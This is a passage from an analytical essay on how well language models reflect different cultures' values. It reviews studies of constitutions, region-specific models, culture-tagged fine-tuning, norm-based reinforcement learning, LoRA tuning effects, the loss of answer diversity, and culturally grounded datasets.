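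One short sentence is a weak cue, and several of the requests already described a clash with tradition, so naming the country may have added little. Jeripity Venkata found that a similar sentence did change a later Claude model's responses, though on dilemmas more about family duty. Some of the firmness is presumably also intended, since a developer may well want Claude to tell a father in any country not to reject his son, but that reason doesn't apply to whether two brothers should go through an uncle.

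Pourdavood also asked Claude the survey questions directly, and reports that on 31 of 47 questions its answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. He overstates this result when he describes these answers as positions that no human population holds. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.02, but in a country with that average it is ordinary for a person to answer 10.

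It is also unclear whether the constitution is responsible, as Pourdavood acknowledges. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, GPT-5.4 was as individualist as Claude, and Haslett and colleagues found an American skew in models from many companies. A constitution may reinforce a leaning that pretraining and ordinary tuning would have produced anyway.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* found that Claude's warmth and rigor vary with language, even after controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. These are differences in manner more than position, so they are compatible with Pourdavood's result. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation or how much of it is desirable, and its constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should differ between languages.

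Users may find it more effective to state a value than to name a country. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study of real conversations, found that Claude supported users' expressed values in about 43% of conversations and reframed them in under 7%. But Claude most strongly supported values such as community building, which few people would dispute.

### Who should write the document

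If a constitution shapes a model's values, it matters who writes it. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through an online platform for public deliberation. According to Pourdavood, a model trained on these principles scored lower on measures of bias than one trained on principles the researchers wrote themselves. Wider participation can evidently change a model, but consulting only Americans could not have added values that Americans don't hold.

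*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for revising the constitutions of national models, using Denmark as an example. Citizens would suggest changes, a deliberative body would decide on them, and each version would record who wrote each provision and why. The paper's most useful idea is to label every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision keeps a minority wording beside the main one, with equal standing, and the same body drafts both so that the minority wording is not written less well. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and reflects the views of a recognisable group. An underdetermined provision leaves the decision until the system is in use, for instance where two countries' laws conflict.

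An Indonesian constitution could then instruct the model to help adults make their own decisions, with a minority text instructing it to first point them to older relatives. Majority voting among judges would have left out the second view. But the model still needs a way to select the text that applies to the person asking. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to whoever trains or deploys the model, who could have it show both views, use one as the default, or refer the question to a human.

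They also simulated sabotage, and the document stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. That is reassuring, but people who take part in good faith may still not represent everyone. A Minangkabau farmer who never hears about the process, for example, can't contribute a minority text.

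The proposal also assumes that training a model on a document works, which may be a fair assumption for broad principles. But an AI judge could misapply a provision such as "respect malu", so the drafters would have to add cases, perhaps hundreds, with verdicts from people who use the word.

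## Which changes to training data close the gap, and at what cost?

A developer who has collected Indonesian verdicts on hundreds of cases can train on them directly instead of adding them to a constitution. The developer can also add new data earlier in training, in a corpus built for one country. Researchers have measured gains from several such changes, but most are small or come from tests that resemble the training data, and some changes made the model worse for other people.

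### Models built for one region

Several countries now have their own language models. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compares six models made for Indian users, including Sarvam-M, Nanda and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. It uses World Values Survey questions, 94 Pew questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and two tests of customs and etiquette. One question asks whether a guest may eat with her left hand.

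The six Indian models matched Indian values no better than the global models did, and some matched them less well than the global model they were built from. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. Changing the prompts made almost no difference.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Rystrøm and colleagues found that most countries' publics resemble each other more than models resemble any of them, so a poor match with Indians doesn't by itself show that a model holds American values. The Pew questions are better evidence because Indians and Americans answer them differently. The etiquette test had only 29 Indian questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points.

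When 115 Indians wrote about a favourite festival, food or public figure, or wrote to ask their boss for a holiday, suggestions from both an Indian and a global model also introduced Westernised or exoticised wording. One would expect exoticised wording from a model whose training data describes Indian festivals mainly from an outsider's perspective.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially for pretraining. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the pretraining data. Some of the Indian models are global models with extra training on Indian languages, much as SEA-LION is an adapted Llama, so we can't infer much from their failure about a model pretrained on Indian writing from the start. All twelve models were also instruction-tuned, so the Western leaning could have come from their SFT data.

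A model's country of origin doesn't guarantee a good fit with that country's values either. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked the Polish model Bielik, Google's Gemma 3 and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, and to rate how important God is in life from 1 to 10. More than half of Chinese respondents to the real survey choose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 when responding as Chinese people. Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone.

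### Filtering for culture and labelling it

Sahu and colleagues' audit produced millions of culture tags, which they tried using in SFT in two ways. Both used a set of 3.1 million examples, which they made by translating 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages.

In one experiment, the researchers took Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion parameters, and tuned it further on only the 15% of examples that the tagger had marked as cultural. In the other, they tuned Tiny Aya's base model on the whole set, once unchanged and once with the tags written into the text. The tagged version included all the audit's tags, not just those for culture, and placed them after each prompt and again before the response. To encourage the model to learn the tags, the researchers removed all the prompt's tags from half of the examples and dropped about half of the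 tags from each example at random.

| Model | NormAd (etiquette) | BLEnD (everyday facts) | BBQ (stereotypes) | Maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global, as released | 70.8 | 32.8 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| The same, after SFT on cultural examples | 71.0 | 32.0 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Base model, after SFT on the whole set | 65.4 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Base model, after SFT on the whole set with tags | 73.4 | 29.0 | 47.3 | 55.1 | 47.2 |

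Tuning on the cultural examples gained 0.2 points on etiquette and lost 5.0 on maths. The set had 475,000 examples, but if the tagger treated all translations of a prompt alike, they came from only about 7,000 different prompts, all originally in English, with nothing new written by people in Java or Malawi. Sahu and colleagues suspect that purpose-made cultural data would work better, as it had in earlier studies. The loss in maths may have little to do with culture, because any long round of tuning with hardly any maths might have the same effect. Tuning on a random 15% of the data would have been a useful comparison.

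The tags did much better, raising the etiquette score by 8.0 points and the stereotype score by 6.0. This was the most successful experiment in a paper subtitled "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", but the tags added no text about any culture, so they can't have supplied a missing value. They presumably helped the model use what it had already learned. A model that writes "Egypt" before it judges a dinner guest's behaviour may be more likely to draw on what it has learned about Egyptian manners. The score for everyday facts, which a model has to have learned already, fell by 1.0.

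It is also unclear whether the culture tags were responsible. The researchers didn't test them separately from the tags for subject, task, language and place, and the general knowledge score rose too, by 2.3 points. The tagged model beat the released one on etiquette but remained far behind it on stereotypes (47.3 against 67.0). Cohere trained the released model on a larger and better-chosen mixture, which evidently raised the stereotype score more than the tags did.

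### Teaching the answers or the principle

Another way to get cultural data is to turn a survey into training examples. CultureLLM (2024) starts with World Values Survey questions and a country's answers, has a language model reword them, and fine-tunes a model on the results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CultureRL* that this teaches a model to imitate answers when it should learn the norm behind them.

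They chose 62 survey questions on which countries differ and turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. They sorted the statements into eight groups by topic. In training, Qwen2.5-3B answered questions made with CultureLLM's method, 500 for each of nine countries, but never saw the answers that came with them. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with the country's statements on that topic and gave it a reward:

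$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it contradicts any statement}\\ +1 & \text{if it supports at least one and contradicts none}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers then trained the model on these rewards with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Liu and colleagues used. The results below are the published scores averaged over the nine countries. Fit to the survey is 100 × (1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence). In the moderation tests, the model has to recognise content such as hate speech and offensive language in each country's main language.

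| Training | Fit to the survey | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| Examples, one model per country | 75.9 | 42.7 |
| Norms, one model per country | 79.5 | 48.3 |
| Examples, one model for all nine | 79.5 | 42.1 |
| Norms, one model for all nine | 82.8 | 48.2 |

The survey column is weak evidence because the norms came from the same survey. The moderation column is more persuasive. Examples of survey answers improved moderation results by about one point and norms improved them by seven, even though the norms contain no guidance on recognising an insult in Korean. Using a language to stand for a country is crude, since Arabic tests, for example, don't specifically measure Iraqi judgment.

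Zhao and colleagues also tried open-ended questions, including one close to Barkin's example. A user who has cut off their family completely asks whether they should still pay for a care home or a funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answered yes, because looking after relatives is a fundamental responsibility in Iraq. The model trained on example survey answers replied that it was understandable to feel conflicted and listed things to consider. Yet both models gave the common Iraqi answer to the related survey questions, so the second model's training on survey answers didn't carry over to its advice.

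GPT-4o preferred the norm-trained models' open-ended answers for most of the nine countries, but it was given the same statements when judging them, and no local people took part. Whether the Iraqi answer is better depends on why the user left. Someone who fled a violent father might find it cruel, and many Iraqis might agree. The reward can't account for this because it penalises any response that contradicts the majority's view.

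The gains on the survey were about as large for countries with little digital text (from 71.7 to 82.6) as for the others (from 73.1 to 82.9). If having little pretraining text made values harder to add later, we would expect smaller gains for the first group. But the survey covers broad values, such as religion and hard work, that every large corpus has plenty of text about.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

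Czolgowski and Iyasele used a narrower method. They compared each model's answers about God with those of 63 groups, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For each model, they picked the five groups it matched worst, then tuned it on those groups' most common answers to survey questions that were not about religion.

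They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that an input $x$ produces

$$Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bielik's training used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes on one processor.

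Its five worst groups were all American, and all improved, by 17% on average. The table gives average distances for everyone, some of them derived from the published averages.

| Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 American groups used in training | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 12 other American groups | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 23 Slovak groups | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 23 Chinese groups | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| All 63 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

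After tuning, the five groups that Bielik fitted worst were all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele say that the tuning redistributed bias instead of removing it. That slightly understates the problem, because the average distance over all 63 groups went up.

They also conclude that Bielik learned how Americans answer surveys, because it improved on a subject it hadn't trained on. This is doubtful because, among the other American groups, Bielik improved on six and got worse on six, and its average barely changed. It may instead have learned to give higher numbers, which would help with religious Americans and Slovaks and hurt with secular Chinese people. Qwen did even worse. Its five worst groups were all Chinese men, and training on their answers to other questions moved it further from four of them.

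Czolgowski and Iyasele explain the damage by saying that a LoRA change applies to every persona alike. But the added term $BAx$ depends on the input, so it could in principle be large for an American persona and close to zero for a Chinese one. Bielik's training data contained only Americans, so training did not push the model to learn this difference. Data from several countries might have prevented the damage. In CultureRL, the models trained on all nine countries at once fitted all nine better than before. Another option is to train a separate set of LoRA weights for each group, as in OpinionGPT, which Czolgowski and Iyasele describe as having eleven sets. This protects the other groups, but the user has to pick a group.

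These results all come from one question about God. A similar experiment on family duties could give different results, because Chinese and American answers may be closer on some of those duties.

### Higher scores, fewer different answers

Training on many countries has its own drawback. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as other people from those countries, based on details such as each person's age, region, class and education.

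For each pair of answers, the similarity $s$ is 1 if they are the same and lower the further apart they are, with no credit for a near miss on questions whose options have no order. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity compares the model's answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ for people from two different countries:

$$D=\mathbb{E}\big[1-s(y_i,y_j)\big]$$

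| | Real people | Models before tuning | Models after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries (out of 100) | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points in every model, but diversity fell sharply. The tuned models gave nearly the same answers for Nigerians as for New Zealanders. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data made little difference.

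A score of this kind rewards flattening differences of opinion. In the earlier example of a country divided over respect for authority, a model that always gave the majority's answer agreed with a random citizen more often than one that reproduced the split. If a persona's details don't help the model predict that person's answer, its best guess is the most common answer. Such details often don't help much. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which a persona's details explained less than 10% of the variation in most subjective judgments.

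The incentive explains only part of this result. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe middle choice, but always answering "trust somewhat" would have earned a higher score by their formula. Twenty respondents per country may have been too few to learn from.

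They also found that, in most cases, tuning kept fewer than 10% of the neurons that had been most active on these questions. They take this as a sign that tuning compresses cultural knowledge into a small space, but don't claim to have shown that this causes the loss of diversity. They tested only SFT and only survey questions.

Flattening could replace one piece of uniform advice with another. A model that now tells every Indonesian in a quarrel to set boundaries might, after tuning, tell them all to turn to an uncle. Its score would go up, but Indonesians who want to handle a quarrel on their own would be worse off. The diversity score wouldn't show this because it compares people from different countries. The number of options chosen would give some warning.

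### What to collect, and from whom

Survey answers, though convenient, may be the wrong material for teaching a model to give advice. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re³Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about their values. They also chose realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each, wrote a response, and listed responses to avoid. They did this both for themselves and according to what they thought their community expected.

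When two values conflicted in a situation, a person's questionnaire correctly predicted which mattered more to them about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People's priorities varied by situation. Self-direction, for instance, mattered more than conformity in decisions about one's own life, but less in matters of law and justice. This may help explain why models trained on survey answers gave such ordinary advice.

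Preference judgments also reflect more than people's values. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring a response in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11% mentioned values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Training on those choices therefore mostly teaches a model to be helpful.

Re³Culture instead records people's reasons for their views directly. One participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first to keep information accurate and the second to protect social order. A model trained only on their conclusions couldn't learn this difference. Yao and colleagues describe and analyse the dataset but report no model that improved by training on it.

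The researchers also used language models to filter its questions. Before any participant saw a question, the models answered it as members of different cultures, and the researchers kept it only if the answers differed in substance. If Koreans and Singaporeans would handle a situation differently but the models' answers don't reflect this, the filter removes the question. The dataset may therefore have the fewest questions about the cultural differences that models handle worst.

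Synthetic data carry a similar risk. Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four cultures, and the simulated people varied less than the real ones. Their answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves, and closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. A model trained on such data would learn a culture's perceived expectations more than its members' own values. It would also learn too little about older people's views, which matter in a family dispute that older relatives are supposed to mediate.

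The language of the data may matter less than its content. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. If that holds elsewhere, an Indonesian who prefers to write in English could still contribute data, and translating an American dataset into Indonesian would mostly spread American advice.

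Researchers have not found a reliable rule for choosing among existing datasets by their style. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, measured features such as vocabulary, repetition and similarity of meaning in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese datasets. They combined these features into three scores per language, then tuned three models on the examples that ranked highest or lowest and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size.

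For Japanese, selecting data with high values of the main score, which mostly reflects similarity of meaning, did better than random selection in eight of 15 trials and worse in one. For Arabic, selecting data with high values of the most useful score did better than random selection in nine trials and worse in two, but selecting low values also did better in eight and worse in three. A score that identifies good data should not favour both extremes, so some of this may be luck. One selection from a Chinese dataset helped Llama and hurt Mistral. Masoud and colleagues conclude that the choice has to depend on the language and the model, which means developers must rely mostly on trial and error.

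### Matching the remedy to the absence

None of these methods suits every kind of gap. Adding tags can't teach a model a custom that was never written down, and building a new corpus is an expensive way to correct a model's defaults.

| What is wrong | Change most likely to help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the value but doesn't express it by default | Tags, or rewards for following a stated norm | Gains on etiquette and moderation tests |
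| Text expressing the value is rare or was filtered out | More local text in pretraining, with gentler filters | No controlled test with a culture |
| The model has only outsiders' descriptions | Cases and reasons written by members | Re³Culture has collected some, with no measured gain yet |
| Nobody has written the value down | Recording it from people who live by it | None |

Survey-based training is hard to place in this table. It strengthens broad leanings that pretraining has already covered, such as respect for parents, and can make the model more willing to act on them. It can't teach the model which relative to approach, because no survey includes that question.

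Community writing, such as the Aya dataset, is the obvious source for values that rarely appear in text. Aya's high share of cultural prompts shows that volunteers will write about their surroundings when asked, but it doesn't show that training on their writing improves a model's advice. To test that, a developer would need to tune two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one with the community's examples and one with translated ones, and have local people compare the answers.

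Unwritten values take the most work to collect, and that work falls on the people who hold them. Re³Culture needed more than 150 participants for each culture, chosen to cover different ages, sexes and regions or ethnic groups. In a language with 3,000 speakers, that would be more than one speaker in 20, and a fair test of the resulting model would need different people. The few with the time and schooling to take part would probably be asked repeatedly, and their views would come to be treated as everyone's.

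Some of them may also refuse. The aunt who carries messages between two brothers is useful partly because nobody discusses what she does. Her family might reasonably prefer a chatbot that gives poor advice to one trained on descriptions of her role.
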